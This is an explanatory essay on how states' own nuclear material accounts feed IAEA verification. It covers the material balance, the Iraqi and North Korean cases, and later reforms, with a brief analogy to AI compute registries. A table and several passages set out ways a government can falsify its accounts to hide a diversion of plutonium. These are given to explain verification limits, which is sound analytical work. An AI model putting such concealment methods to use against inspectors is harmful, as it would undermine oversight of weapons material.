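# When the reporting government may be the violator: national accounts in arms control and AI verification

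## How a state's own nuclear accounts enter verification

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in Vienna, checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. Its inspections, measurements and analysis are together called safeguards, and according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, it applied them in 190 states that year. Staff at a plant weigh their plutonium and record the result, and a government office collects the plant's figures and sends them to the IAEA. An inspector later visits the plant to check the figures. The inspector has to rule out that the same government that reported them has moved some of the plutonium into a bomb program.

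Early planners hoped to avoid relying on states' own accounts. Jennekens (1988), then the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, recalled that they envisioned an international organization that would own and physically hold all the nuclear material of interest. That was not viable, so the agency checks national activities instead. Because the material stays in national hands, someone in each country has to count it day by day, and the IAEA is far too small to do that. In 2020 it had about 270 safeguards inspectors and 148 million euros for verification worldwide, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Introduction to International Safeguards*. The agency does no primary accounting of nuclear material, as Johnston and Maerli (2003) pointed out in *International vs. Domestic Nuclear Safeguards*, and relies on what its member states count.

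### From the plant to Vienna

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires every member without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. A committee open to all IAEA members wrote the template for these agreements in 82 meetings between June 1970 and March 1971 (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020, *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*). The IAEA published it as *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. Each state signs its own agreement based on the template, which is not binding by itself.

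Under paragraph 7 of INFCIRC/153, a state must establish and maintain a state system of accounting for and control of its nuclear material (SSAC). The IAEA then verifies the system's findings, and must make its own measurements and observations in doing so. Paragraph 31 adds that the agency should make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating its work unnecessarily. The IAEA later said the drafting committee wanted a national body to do as much of the groundwork as it could, with international safeguards building on that work.

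The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* (2008) describes how a plant's records become reports to the agency. The unit of account is the material balance area, a plant or part of one where staff can measure all nuclear material that crosses the boundary and take stock of all that is inside. The plant's operator keeps records for each area and prepares reports from them, which go to a national authority and then to the IAEA. The state's initial report lists all the material that falls under its agreement and is due within 30 days of the end of the month in which the agreement takes effect. The IAEA builds its own inventory of the country's nuclear material from this report. After that, the state must report any change in an area's stock within 30 days of the end of the month in which it happened, and a full balance within 30 days of a stocktaking.

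Besides passing on reports, a national authority sets the accounting requirements for operators and checks that they comply. INFCIRC/153 lists the elements of a state system, such as a measurement system, stocktaking procedures and records. In the United States, for example, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) turned these elements into national regulations, with penalties for operators who break them.

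IAEA inspectors then check the state's reports against the plant's records and the nuclear material itself. They count and weigh items and take samples that the agency's own laboratory in Seibersdorf, Austria, can analyze. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits, and together with the visits they provide continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of where declared items have been. The agency also compares what the sender and receiver of a shipment each reported. This check is much more useful when the two answer to different governments.

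### Striking the balance

At each stocktaking the operator compares the stock that the books imply with the stock that is there. The difference is the material unaccounted for:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Receipts here include every increase, such as plutonium that forms in a reactor, and shipments include every decrease, such as waste and accidental loss. Suppose a plant began the year with 100 kg of plutonium, received 40 kg and shipped 35 kg. Its books should show 105 kg. If the year-end stocktaking finds 104.5 kg, the balance is 100 + 40 − 35 − 104.5 = 0.5 kg, which is unaccounted for.

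Material unaccounted for may well not be missing. The IAEA handbook gives zero as the normal result for a plant that handles only countable items, such as sealed fuel assemblies. Measurement errors make a nonzero figure normal at plants that handle powders and liquids. The figure can even be negative, when staff find more material than the books imply. The agency therefore treats the figure as an estimate of how much material could have been diverted, not as proof that any was. Diversion means moving declared material or equipment to a forbidden or unknown use.

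Whether a gap should worry an inspector depends on how large it is compared with the measurement error. Suppose each of the four quantities in the example has an independent error of 1 percent, a round number chosen for illustration. The uncertainty on the balance is then the square root of the sum of the squared errors, √(1.0² + 0.4² + 0.35² + 1.045²), or about 1.5 kg. A gap of 0.5 kg is a third of that, so an inspector can conclude almost nothing from it.

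The other measure is the significant quantity, roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one nuclear weapon, allowing for processing losses. It is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235. The agency aims to detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month if the plutonium or highly enriched uranium is separated, and within three months if it is in spent fuel.

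If the agency accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants a 95 percent chance of catching a real loss, the smallest loss it can reliably detect is, by standard statistics, about 3.3 times the uncertainty. In the example that is 5 kg, well under 8 kg, so this plant's accounts are good enough to catch the loss of one weapon's worth. In a plant ten times larger with the same percentage errors, the smallest detectable loss would be about 50 kg, or six significant quantities. Carlson and colleagues describe how the IAEA and groups of states had to write special guidelines for reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from spent fuel, because planners expected so much plutonium to pass through them that accountancy could not detect the loss of 8 kg over a year. Inspectors at such plants have to rely heavily on seals, cameras and continuous monitoring.

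INFCIRC/153 also makes the state's own system responsible for estimating the precision of its measurements. A state that wants to hide a loss within the measurement error can therefore influence the estimate of that error, which is one reason the agency's own measurements matter so much.

### Operators, individuals and governments

*Objectives, Diversion of Nuclear Material, and the IAEA Safeguards System* (Buechler, 1983) is an IAEA training text for people who run state accounting systems. It lists facility operators, individuals or groups of individuals, and states as possible diverters of nuclear material.

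A state system of accounting is the right tool for catching a thief at the plant or an operator who sells material on the side. The government stands to lose if they succeed, and it can make the rules, send its own inspectors to the plant without asking anyone, and punish whoever it catches. The IAEA handbook gives the system a national purpose, to detect losses and unauthorized use or removal of material, and an international purpose, to support safeguards.

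If the government itself is diverting plutonium, the same staff weigh the material and the same office compiles the reports, but they all answer to the diverter. Johnston and Maerli contrast this with domestic security, where the defender owns the plant and the material, and the adversary has to break in or bribe somebody. In international safeguards, the adversary owns both and employs the staff. An employee who falsifies a record for the government may therefore be following orders, whereas helping a thief would betray the country. It is hard to dispute that a government also has more resources than an individual or small group, though Johnston and Maerli's figure of a million to a billion times more is a rough guess.

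The IAEA has long accepted, at least in principle, that a state reporting on its own nuclear material may be diverting it. Buechler wrote that the agency assumes a small but finite probability that the state will try, and that the agency cannot delegate its safeguards duties to the state or to any body the state appoints. In 1981 Gruemm, then head of the safeguards department, compared inspectors to airport guards, who have to treat every passenger as a possible carrier of weapons, including the well-dressed ones. The agency's job requires this suspicion, which implies nothing about any particular country.

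Buechler also listed ways to conceal a removal. To illustrate them with the plant from the earlier example, suppose the government takes 8 kg of plutonium, leaving 96.5 kg in the store.

| What the books then show | Opening stock (kg) | Receipts (kg) | Shipments and discards (kg) | Closing stock (kg) | Unaccounted for (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest entries | 100 | 40 | 35 | 96.5 | 8.5 |
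| 8 kg left out of the receipts | 100 | 32 | 35 | 96.5 | 0.5 |
| An invented discard of 8 kg | 100 | 40 | 43 | 96.5 | 0.5 |
| Dummy items in the store | 100 | 40 | 35 | 104.5 | 0.5 |

With accurate entries, the gap is more than five times the uncertainty. Any one of the false entries reduces it to the harmless half kilogram, so a balance that closes is weak evidence if one party wrote all four numbers.

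The tricks differ in how long inspectors have to catch them. Dummy items have to fool the inspectors at every stocktaking until the operator finds a permanent way to write the material off. An invented discard can be checked only at the time, so if nobody catches it then, Buechler noted, nobody ever will. An unrecorded receipt conflicts with the sender's reports, if the sender makes any (Buechler had in mind deliveries from plants outside safeguards). A government can also borrow material from another of its plants for the day of the inspection and return it afterwards, which would be much harder for an operator acting alone. Or it can take the plutonium, leave the shortfall in the accounts and attribute it to measurement error.

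To catch any of this, the agency needs evidence that the government did not produce. Its main source is its own measurements, which are good evidence, though the government still has some influence over the conditions in which they are made. Inspectors sometimes have to use the operator's instruments and then find ways to authenticate the readings. They also leave their own equipment in the plant between visits, under seals that Johnston and Maerli considered too weak for a building the adversary owns.

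Under paragraph 81(b) of INFCIRC/153, the effectiveness of a state's accounting system is one of the criteria for how many routine inspections a plant receives and how intensive they are. A system gets credit if plant operators are functionally independent of it. This makes good sense for theft by operators or individuals, since a strong national regulator leaves less for the IAEA to do, but much less sense for diversion by the government. A regulator that is independent of the plants can still be entirely dependent on the government, and a country with excellent accountants is better placed to produce a convincing false balance. The paragraph also counts how well the state's reports agree with the IAEA's own verification, which is harder to fake.

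### Correctness and completeness

A state's declaration is what it formally reports about its material, sites or activities. Inspectors can ask whether everything in the declaration is as declared (correctness) and whether it includes everything the state was obliged to declare (completeness). The material balance, the seals and the samples from listed plants provide evidence almost entirely about correctness.

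Older safeguards texts used the word "complete" in a narrower sense. Buechler (1983) called a state's information complete if it covered all the nuclear material that had been present in the material balance area. An inspector could confirm this without asking whether any area was missing from the list.

In the original example, the plant has honest books and a gap of 0.5 kg. The same government could build a second plant elsewhere in the country and not list it. If the unlisted plant uses uranium from a domestic mine and exchanges no material with the listed one, none of its material enters the listed plant's opening stock, receipts, shipments or closing stock, so it cannot affect the balance. With perfect instruments, inspectors might shrink the 0.5 kg gap to zero, but they would learn nothing about the unlisted plant. Adding up the balances of every listed plant in the country does not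 help either, because the total leaves out unlisted plants.

INFCIRC/153 exempts material in mining and ore processing from safeguards, so domestic uranium need not appear in a state's accounts until it is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment. A government that reaches that stage in an undeclared workshop breaks its agreement, but the accounts contain no earlier entry to contradict it. Inspectors' access also depends on what the state declares. To check an initial report, they may go where that report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates that nuclear material is present. For routine inspections, they may go only to agreed points in the declared plants and to the records.

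The accounts are still useful against a determined government because they force it to keep the hidden chain fully separate, from ore to weapon, which is slower and more expensive than taking material from an existing plant. Carlson and colleagues explain that IAEA analysts assumed a state bent on weapons would have undeclared plants and would move material between them and the declared ones, so they designed inspections to detect traces of those transfers at the declared plants. The one-month deadline for plutonium also rests on the assumption that an undeclared plant may be ready to process what the state takes.

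Before 1991 the agency recognized that a state might have a nuclear program wholly separate from its declared one, but did not look for one. Carlson and colleagues give the agency's three reasons: inspectors using the methods of the time would have had nothing to observe, governments would not accept inspectors who roamed their territory like an international police force, and states with their own means of detection would presumably pass on what they found. The last reason is the weakest, because it left the agency dependent on other governments choosing to share what they knew.

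Hibbs, Kuchinov and colleagues stress in *IAEA Safeguards* that the agency concentrated on declared material as a matter of practice, although it always had the right and the obligation to see that safeguards covered all the nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities, declared or not. In February 1992, after inspectors had found undeclared work in Iraq, the agency's Board of Governors confirmed that the agency must give assurance that states' declarations are both correct and complete. In its public statement on safeguards for 1991, the agency conceded that states could break their agreements without detection, particularly at undeclared sites. Later reforms widened what inspectors could ask for and where they could go. The main ones were the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement modeled on a 1997 text, and a firmer claim to special inspections, which go beyond routine ones and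 may extend to undeclared places.

A compute registry is an official list of AI chips and data centers, with their owners and locations. The same problem arises if a government keeps the registry of its own chips and data centers, because inspectors could find every listed chip in place while an unlisted data center runs elsewhere.

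## Iraq before 1991: accurate accounts beside a hidden program

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s it declared to the IAEA a small research program at a single site, the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, about 20 miles south of Baghdad. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne 1992) lists the main declared facilities there as the Soviet-supplied IRT-5000 research reactor, the smaller French Tammuz-2 reactor, a small laboratory for making fuel, and a storage facility. The reactor fuel included 39.5 kg of highly enriched uranium, which when new contained about 33 kg of uranium-235, somewhat more than one significant quantity.

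Inspectors came twice a year, in April and November. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, an oral history from a U.S. national laboratory, former IAEA staff recall that inspectors could enter only the four declared locations on a site with hundreds of buildings. Thorne estimates that the declared areas covered little more than a quarter of the site. After Israel bombed an unfinished French reactor there in 1981, Iraq surrounded the complex with an earth bank at least 30 meters high. Khidhir Hamza, a senior Iraqi nuclear official who later defected, said that escorts led inspectors along set paths that avoided the secret buildings, and that staff rehearsed their answers for days beforehand. According to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*, Iraq also knew the agency's methods well because an Iraqi physicist had served as an IAEA inspector.

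On 27 November 1990, nearly four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the IAEA announced that its inspectors could account for all the material under safeguards, according to a British minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990). A week later, another member asked whether the government would seek a report on how reliable that inspection had been. The minister replied, "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures" (Hansard, 1990). As far as anyone has since established, the inspectors were right about the fuel.

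### What the inspectors had missed

In April 1991, after a U.S.-led coalition had driven Iraq out of Kuwait, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 687 as a condition of the ceasefire. It required Iraq to declare everything it had relevant to nuclear weapons and gave IAEA teams far wider access than any safeguards agreement did. A separate UN commission did the same work for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and helped the nuclear teams.

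A year later, Davis and Kay, two members of those teams, estimated in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992) that the program had employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that its equipment and labor between 1981 and 1991 were worth perhaps $5–10 billion, though the dollar figure is very rough. Albright (1997), in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons*, put the cost of the enrichment work, the largest part of the program, at more than $1 billion. By either estimate, the program was far larger than the one Iraq had declared.

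Most of the effort went into enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from the natural 0.7 percent to the roughly 90 percent that weapon designers prefer. Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation. A machine accelerates a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the beam into a circle. The circle's radius grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so uranium-238 follows a circle about 0.6 percent wider than uranium-235 does. In the largest Iraqi machines, which had a radius of 1.2 meters, the two beams would be about 15 mm apart after half a turn, far enough for separate pockets to catch them. Each machine yields very little, so a plant needs dozens of them and a great deal of electricity. The United States had used such machines, called calutrons, in the Second World War and then abandoned them. Davis and Kay write that the IAEA, national intelligence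 agencies and independent experts all made a major error by failing to consider that another country might use them.

Iraq developed its calutrons at Tuwaitha, the site that inspectors visited every April and November. In 1990 it began installing production machines at Tarmiya, north of Baghdad. It planned to have 90 there and had eight when the war began. It buried the power lines to hide how much electricity the plant used. It also built a twin plant about 200 km northwest of Baghdad, at Ash Sharqat, which might survive if someone found and bombed Tarmiya.

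These plants had produced very little by January 1991. By Iraq's figures, which Albright reports, Tuwaitha had made about 640 grams of uranium at an average enrichment of 7.2 percent, and Tarmiya about 685 grams at 4 percent. Together these contained about 73 grams of uranium-235, or 0.3 percent of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Only about 7 grams of the uranium was enriched to 20 percent or more.

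It is less clear how close Iraq was to having enough enriched uranium for a bomb. Davis and Kay estimated that it needed 18 to 30 months. Albright, who later worked through the program's monthly progress reports, thought it would have taken until mid-1993 at the earliest with natural uranium as feed, and probably a year or two longer. In its best month, Tarmiya ran at about 5 percent of its design output. Early estimates of Iraq's progress were higher partly because inspectors relied on what Iraqi scientists told them. Jaffar Dhia Jaffar, the physicist who led the program, had led them to believe that his team had solved many of the machines' problems. A government's account of its own program can evidently overstate its progress as well as understate it, and once the program was exposed, Jaffar's pride in his machines gave him a reason to exaggerate.

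A second group worked on centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. German experts sold this group classified drawings, components and well over a hundred technical reports. Iraq wanted 1,000 machines that would make 10 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year, but was still some years from having them. In September 1991 inspectors in Baghdad seized documents on the design of an implosion bomb, in which conventional explosives squeeze a core of uranium or plutonium. Iraq had built a center for this work at Al Atheer.

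Iraq still had all the fuel it had declared. At the height of the bombing, Iraqi staff had moved the irradiated fuel out of Tuwaitha and buried it in pits on farmland. The first postwar inspection team, in May 1991, feared that Iraq had hidden the declared fuel, but Iraqi staff readily showed the inspectors where it was and helped them measure it. By February 1994 the IAEA had shipped all the weapon-usable fuel out of the country.

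Iraq's accounts of its declared fuel were therefore accurate, but the agency could learn almost nothing from them about what Iraq had not declared. The hidden program relied mostly on nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that Iraq had never reported. According to Thorne, Iraq had bought some of this from Brazil, Niger and Portugal and extracted some from its own phosphate ore. None of it passed through the declared fuel store, so the accounts there still balanced.

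The hidden program overlapped slightly with the declared one. Iraqi staff secretly made a few kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiated it in the IRT-5000 reactor and extracted plutonium from it, according to the IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991). Inspectors missed this even though Iraq had declared the reactor. Davis and Kay put the yield at about 3 grams, and report a similar amount from fuel that the IAEA had agreed to exempt from safeguards. Jacques Baute, who later led the agency's Iraq team, points out in the PNNL history that Iraq could use even the inspected buildings for other purposes between April and November.

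### The 1990 plan to seize the declared fuel

In mid-August 1990, two weeks after the invasion of Kuwait, Iraq's leaders ordered a crash program to build one bomb within six months. Their enrichment plants were far from ready, so they decided to take the highly enriched uranium in the safeguarded reactor fuel. Unlike the secret enrichment work, which left the declared stock alone, this plan called for diverting declared material, the violation that material accounting is designed to detect.

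Engineers installed equipment for dissolving the fuel in a shielded building at Tuwaitha, and it was ready by mid-January 1991. They had cut the ends off one fresh fuel element when the coalition's bombing began on 17 January and destroyed the building. Iraq never extracted any uranium from the fuel, and the world learned of the plan only in 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the general who had run the weapons programs, defected to Jordan. The IAEA was correct when it reported in November 1990 that all the fuel was present, but Iraq had ordered the fuel taken three months earlier.

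The diversion, as ordered, would have fallen between two of the twice-yearly inspections. According to the Middle East Policy Council, Iraq meant to start on the fuel after the November inspection. The six-month deadline, counted from mid-August, fell in mid-February, two months before inspectors were due back. If Iraq had kept to its timetable, it would have had a bomb before inspectors counted the fuel again.

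The work was running late. Iraqi engineers later said they had planned to process one fuel element a day, beginning with the fresh and lightly irradiated ones. Starting in mid-January, they would have used up about 90 of the 175 elements by mid-April. Inspectors can count fuel elements, so they would probably have discovered the loss on their April visit, unless Iraq turned them away or made convincing dummies. Albright judged that the bomb would not have been ready until the summer or the end of 1991. Inspectors would then have discovered the loss some months before Iraq had a bomb, but mainly because Iraq had missed its own deadline.

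This was too slow by the agency's own standard, since inspectors who came every five to seven months could not meet a one-month deadline, or even the three months allowed for spent fuel. The fresh fuel alone held only about 11 kg of uranium-235, less than half a significant quantity, which may be why they did not come more often. A warning would not have returned the uranium either. The IAEA could have reported Iraq to the Security Council, but the Council had already imposed an embargo and authorized a war.

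### Four declarations in four months

Between April and July 1991 Iraq gave the UN and the IAEA a series of declarations, each longer than the one before.

| Date in 1991 | What Iraq declared | What it still left out or denied |
|---|---|---|
| 18 April | Nothing that Resolution 687 covered | Even the reactor fuel already under safeguards |
| 27 April | The nuclear material the IAEA already knew of, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant at Al Qaim | All enrichment and weapon sites, and much larger stocks of uranium |
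| 7 July | Electromagnetic, centrifuge and chemical enrichment, laboratory work on plutonium, and the unreported uranium | All weapon design, the main centrifuge laboratory, and any breach of the treaty |
| Late July | More nuclear material, with details of the secret plutonium production | All weapon design and the main centrifuge laboratory |

The IAEA's own files were enough to show that the declaration of 18 April was plainly false, since the agency had been inspecting weapon-usable fuel in Iraq for years. The head of its Iraq team wrote the next day to ask for an explanation, and Iraq sent the second version within eight days.

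Iraq moved from its second declaration to its third only after outside evidence emerged. The first inspection team found that Iraqi crews had stripped the suspect buildings at Tuwaitha, burned records and scattered rubble from elsewhere to cover traces. Iraq described Tarmiya as a transformer factory, but inspectors noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. Veterans of the American wartime program recognized the layout of a calutron plant in the inspectors' photographs. Around the same time, an Iraqi engineer defected and described the electromagnetic program, and reconnaissance photographs showed workers digging up large discs near Tuwaitha as soon as the first team had left.

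The discs were magnet parts. Inspectors traced them to a military camp on 23 June, but guards kept the inspectors out for three days, and by then the camp was empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at a second camp, at Falluja, and guards again refused them entry. Two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy of about a hundred trucks leaving by the back. Others drove around the camp, caught up with the trucks and photographed the equipment, while Iraqi security men fired shots. Nine days later Iraq admitted to the enrichment program. On 18 July the IAEA's Board of Governors found that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement.

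Iraq kept up the pattern after July. It denied any work on weapons until inspectors seized the design documents, then in October admitted to "research and studies". It concealed the location of its main centrifuge laboratory, at Rashdiya, until Kamel defected four years later. The IAEA reports excerpted in the Federation of American Scientists' *IAEA and Iraqi Nuclear Weapons* describe a government that admitted things only after inspections had exposed them. This is one reason so few governments believed Iraq's 2002 declaration, which turned out to be largely true.

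The false declarations were still useful to the inspectors. Baute recalls that the IAEA compared each version with earlier ones, with what inspectors saw and with what other states reported, and then asked Iraq about the contradictions. Iraq made this easier by putting forward spokesmen who did not understand the work they were describing. By 1997 the declaration ran to several thousand pages, and the IAEA found no significant discrepancies with its own picture of the program. The agency still cautioned that some uncertainty was inevitable in any countrywide search for things that are easy to hide.

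### Missing powers or unused ones

There are two common explanations for why the IAEA missed all this before the war. One is that inspectors had no legal right to look further. They had access to four places at Tuwaitha, and Iraq had to describe only those places and the nuclear material in them. Baute takes roughly this view. He argues that governments in general had designed the system on the assumption that a country that signed the treaty would keep its word. He thinks the agency could have learned that something was going on in Iraq, but would have needed wider rights to find out what.

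The other explanation is that the agency already had the power it needed. Davis and Kay note that it had never used its authority to call for special inspections, and that no treaty member had ever asked for one in Iraq or offered information to support a request. Under INFCIRC/153, the agency may make a special inspection if it considers that the information from the state and from routine inspections is not enough to do its job. It must consult the state about access to additional places, but if the state refuses, the Board can declare the matter essential and urgent and require the state to comply.

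Pursuit's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* lists several warning signs that led to no extra scrutiny: press reports of nuclear smuggling, unexplained events at Iraqi facilities, Saddam Hussein's public statements of his nuclear ambitions and the Israeli raid of 1981. Inspectors were not allowed to consider press reports when judging a state's compliance. Davis and Kay add that the agency's leaders had a policy against working with intelligence agencies and would probably have turned down their information.

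The second explanation seems stronger for Tuwaitha and for the centrifuge program. Iraqi buyers had left evidence of their activity across Europe, and the undeclared buildings stood beside the declared ones. The agency had the legal power to seek a special inspection of either on suspicion, but its own rules on evidence kept it from assembling the case for one.

Neither explanation fits Tarmiya well. Iraq did the electromagnetic work almost entirely with its own people and ordinary equipment, and Baute thinks that hardly anyone outside the core group knew about it. An inspector in 1989 with the right to go anywhere in the country would still have needed a reason to choose a supposed transformer factory. The teams had that right in 1991, and they still needed a defector, aerial photographs and a chase to establish what the plant was for. The agency needed legal access, but it lacked information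 at least as much.

### The reforms, 1991 to 1997

In February 1992 the Board of Governors reaffirmed the agency's right to make special inspections. The Board created no new law, but it signaled to the secretariat that it would back a request for one. North Korea refused the first contested request in 1993.

The Board also changed when states must report new plants. Until then, the standard arrangements normally required a state to supply design information no later than 180 days before nuclear material first arrived. A government could therefore build an entire enrichment plant and, as long as it was still empty, say truthfully that no report was due. From 1992 the agency asked states to report as soon as they decided to build. Iraq's report on Tarmiya would have been years overdue under the new rule, but Iraq did not report the plant under the old rule either. The new rule still helps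 inspectors who find a half-built plant, because they no longer have to accept the state's claim that it was about to declare it.

A larger change was the use of intelligence from other governments, which states first gave the agency on a significant scale during the Iraq inspections. The best example is the September 1991 raid on offices in Baghdad, when a tip about the documents arrived before Iraq had moved them. Baute warns against giving intelligence all the credit. He considers defectors' information important but a limited share of the total, and he notes in *Timeline Iraq* (Baute 2004) that informants can embellish or invent stories that nobody can check without inspectors on the ground. States also choose what to pass on and may have their own reasons for accusing a rival. The agency can best use intelligence to decide where to look, and then rely on its own findings as proof.

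Environmental sampling gave inspectors a new way to get such proof. Work with uranium releases microscopic particles that settle on walls and equipment and are very hard to clean away completely. An inspector wipes a surface with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the share of uranium-235 in single particles. If the uranium in a particle from a transformer factory is several percent uranium-235, somebody has brought enriched uranium there, whatever the owner says. According to Baute, particle analysis helped inspectors corner Iraqi officials about Tarmiya. The method shows what kind of work took place but not how much, and the inspector has to reach the building or somewhere close by. It is hard to say whether wipes from the four permitted locations at Tuwaitha would have picked up particles from the calutron building.

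At the end of 1993 the Board approved a project to turn these lessons into a general system. It was called Programme 93+2 because it was planned to finish in two years, before a treaty conference in 1995. Richard Hooper, who managed it, says in the PNNL history that the Iraqi case had shown that any reform had to give strong assurance that nothing undeclared was going on at the places inspectors already visited.

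The agency divided its proposals into those it could adopt under existing safeguards agreements and those that needed new legal authority. This division is probably the best available evidence on the two explanations for the failure in Iraq. The first group included environmental sampling where inspectors already had access, the use of open sources, and more unannounced inspections, so the agency could in principle have done these in the 1980s. The second group included regular access to the other buildings at a site like Tuwaitha and a much broader declaration.

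That second group became the model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997. A state that adopts it has to declare much more than nuclear material:

- every building on a nuclear site, and what it is for
- uranium mines and ore-processing plants
- nuclear fuel-cycle research, even if it involves no nuclear material
- the manufacture and export of certain specialized equipment, such as centrifuge parts

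Inspectors can ask to enter any place on a declared nuclear site to check that nothing undeclared is there. They must normally give 24 hours' notice, or as little as two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection. They may also take environmental samples elsewhere in the country, at places the agency names.

The state still decides whether to adopt the protocol, and it writes the expanded declaration itself. It can arrange "managed access", which lets it shield sensitive equipment or commercial secrets as long as inspectors can still answer their question. If it says it cannot admit them to a place away from its declared sites, it must make every reasonable effort to satisfy them by other means, such as sampling at an adjacent location. Taking samples across a wide area requires separate approval from the Board and consultation with the state.

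Baute objects to press descriptions of the protocol as "anytime, anywhere" access. Inspectors had something close to that in Iraq under Resolution 687, and he doubts any country would agree to it unless, like Iraq, it had just lost a war.

Baute argues that, with the protocol's authority, the agency could have prevented Iraq from developing most of its secret work in undeclared buildings at Tuwaitha. That is plausible, because the agency could have visited any of those buildings at short notice. The protocol would have helped less at Tarmiya, which was not part of a declared site, so the agency would have needed some lead before asking to go there. Iraq could also have declined to sign, or signed and moved the work elsewhere. It had already moved its centrifuge team from Tuwaitha to Rashdiya in 1987, before the protocol existed.

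## North Korea in 1992: a declaration contradicted by samples

Iraq had left its secret plants out of its nuclear accounts. A year after the first discoveries in Iraq, the IAEA found that North Korea had given a false account of a plant it had declared and let inspectors enter.

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with power reactors. The treaty gave it 18 months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. According to *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA* (Fischer, 1997), the agreement was nearly five years overdue when it took effect on 10 April 1992. (The DPRK, or Democratic People's Republic of Korea, is North Korea.) Until then the IAEA had safeguarded only a small Soviet-supplied research reactor there, the IRT, and one related facility.

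North Korea sent the IAEA its initial report on 4 May 1992. Most of the plants it listed were at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex about 100 km north of the capital. They included a graphite reactor that had run since 1986 and a building called the Radiochemical Laboratory. The reactor was small, with an electrical output of 5 megawatts, but it followed a design Britain had used in the 1950s to make plutonium for weapons. The laboratory was 180 meters long and six stories high. Hans Blix, then the IAEA's director general, toured it that May and said that, once complete, it would count as a reprocessing plant.

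North Korean officials said that the laboratory had separated about 100 grams of plutonium from a few damaged fuel rods, in a single run in the spring of 1990. *North Korean Plutonium Production* (Albright, 1994) gives more exact figures: the rods had contained about 130 grams, of which the plant recovered 90 and lost 40 to waste and equipment. That would be about 70 of the reactor's roughly 8,000 rods, and the 90 grams was about 1 percent of a significant quantity. The officials also said that they had separated a few grams from IRT fuel in 1975 and had built nothing in between.

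These figures balance, since 90 and 40 make 130. A 30 percent loss is high but believable for a new plant. An inspector who had only the books would have found little to object to.

### Dating the plutonium

Inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste, and wiped surfaces inside the laboratory's glove boxes, the sealed cabinets where workers handle freshly purified plutonium. In PNNL's oral history, former IAEA staff recall that North Korea agreed to the wipes voluntarily and did not know how much inspectors could learn from them. The agency had only just gained access to the technique through its work in Iraq. Laboratories could analyze as little as a few femtograms (millionths of a billionth of a gram) of plutonium.

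The first test dated the separation. Reactor plutonium contains a little plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Reprocessing removes the americium that has built up, so freshly separated plutonium has almost none. After t years, a fraction e^(−0.0485t) of the original plutonium-241 is left, and the rest has turned into americium. The americium has a half-life of more than 400 years, so the calculation can ignore its decay. Dividing the second amount by the first gives:

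americium-241 / plutonium-241 ≈ e^(0.0485t) − 1

A ratio of 0.05 therefore means that about one year has passed since separation, 0.10 means two years and 0.16 means three. These figures illustrate the method and are not IAEA data. Measured in mid-1992, these ratios would indicate plutonium separated in 1991, 1990 and 1989. If North Korea had separated plutonium only in 1990, as it declared, every wipe should have given a ratio of about 0.10. The IAEA's measurements instead fitted separate campaigns in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

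Such a date can be wrong in several ways, but most of them cannot make one campaign look like three. A slightly wrong half-life changes all the ages in the same proportion. Albright's calculation used an older value of 13.2 years, which would make three-year-old plutonium look about three months younger. A wipe that picks up dust from two campaigns gives a date between them, so mixing can hide a campaign but cannot produce a date outside the true range. If the plant failed to remove all the americium, the plutonium would look too old, which might explain an apparent campaign in 1989 but not one in 1991.

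Cleaning is a more serious problem, because the operators had used solvents inside the glove boxes, and a solvent that removed more of one element than the other could shift the ratio in either direction. Albright accepts that this kind of analysis can be disputed for that reason. But the IAEA also took wipes from nearby areas where nobody had used solvents, and found the same sort of inconsistency.

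### Plutonium and waste that did not match

The second test compared the plutonium with the waste. When uranium-238 in a reactor absorbs a neutron, it turns into plutonium-239 after two quick decays. Some of this absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, so the share of plutonium-240 rises the longer the fuel stays in the reactor. By Albright's figures, it is a little under 2.5 percent at a burn-up of 300 megawatt-days per tonne and 4.3 percent at 600. (Burn-up is the heat that the reactor has extracted from each tonne of fuel.)

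Reprocessing separates chemical elements but not the isotopes of a single element, so purified plutonium and the traces of plutonium left in its waste should contain the same mix of isotopes. At Yongbyon, the share of plutonium-240 in the waste and the glove boxes differed from the share in the plutonium that North Korea had presented, which meant that the plant had also processed other fuel.

In a Security Council briefing that the IAEA (1993) published, Blix compared the declared plutonium and the declared waste to two gloves that do not match. He said there should be other waste that matched the declared plutonium, and other plutonium that matched the declared waste.

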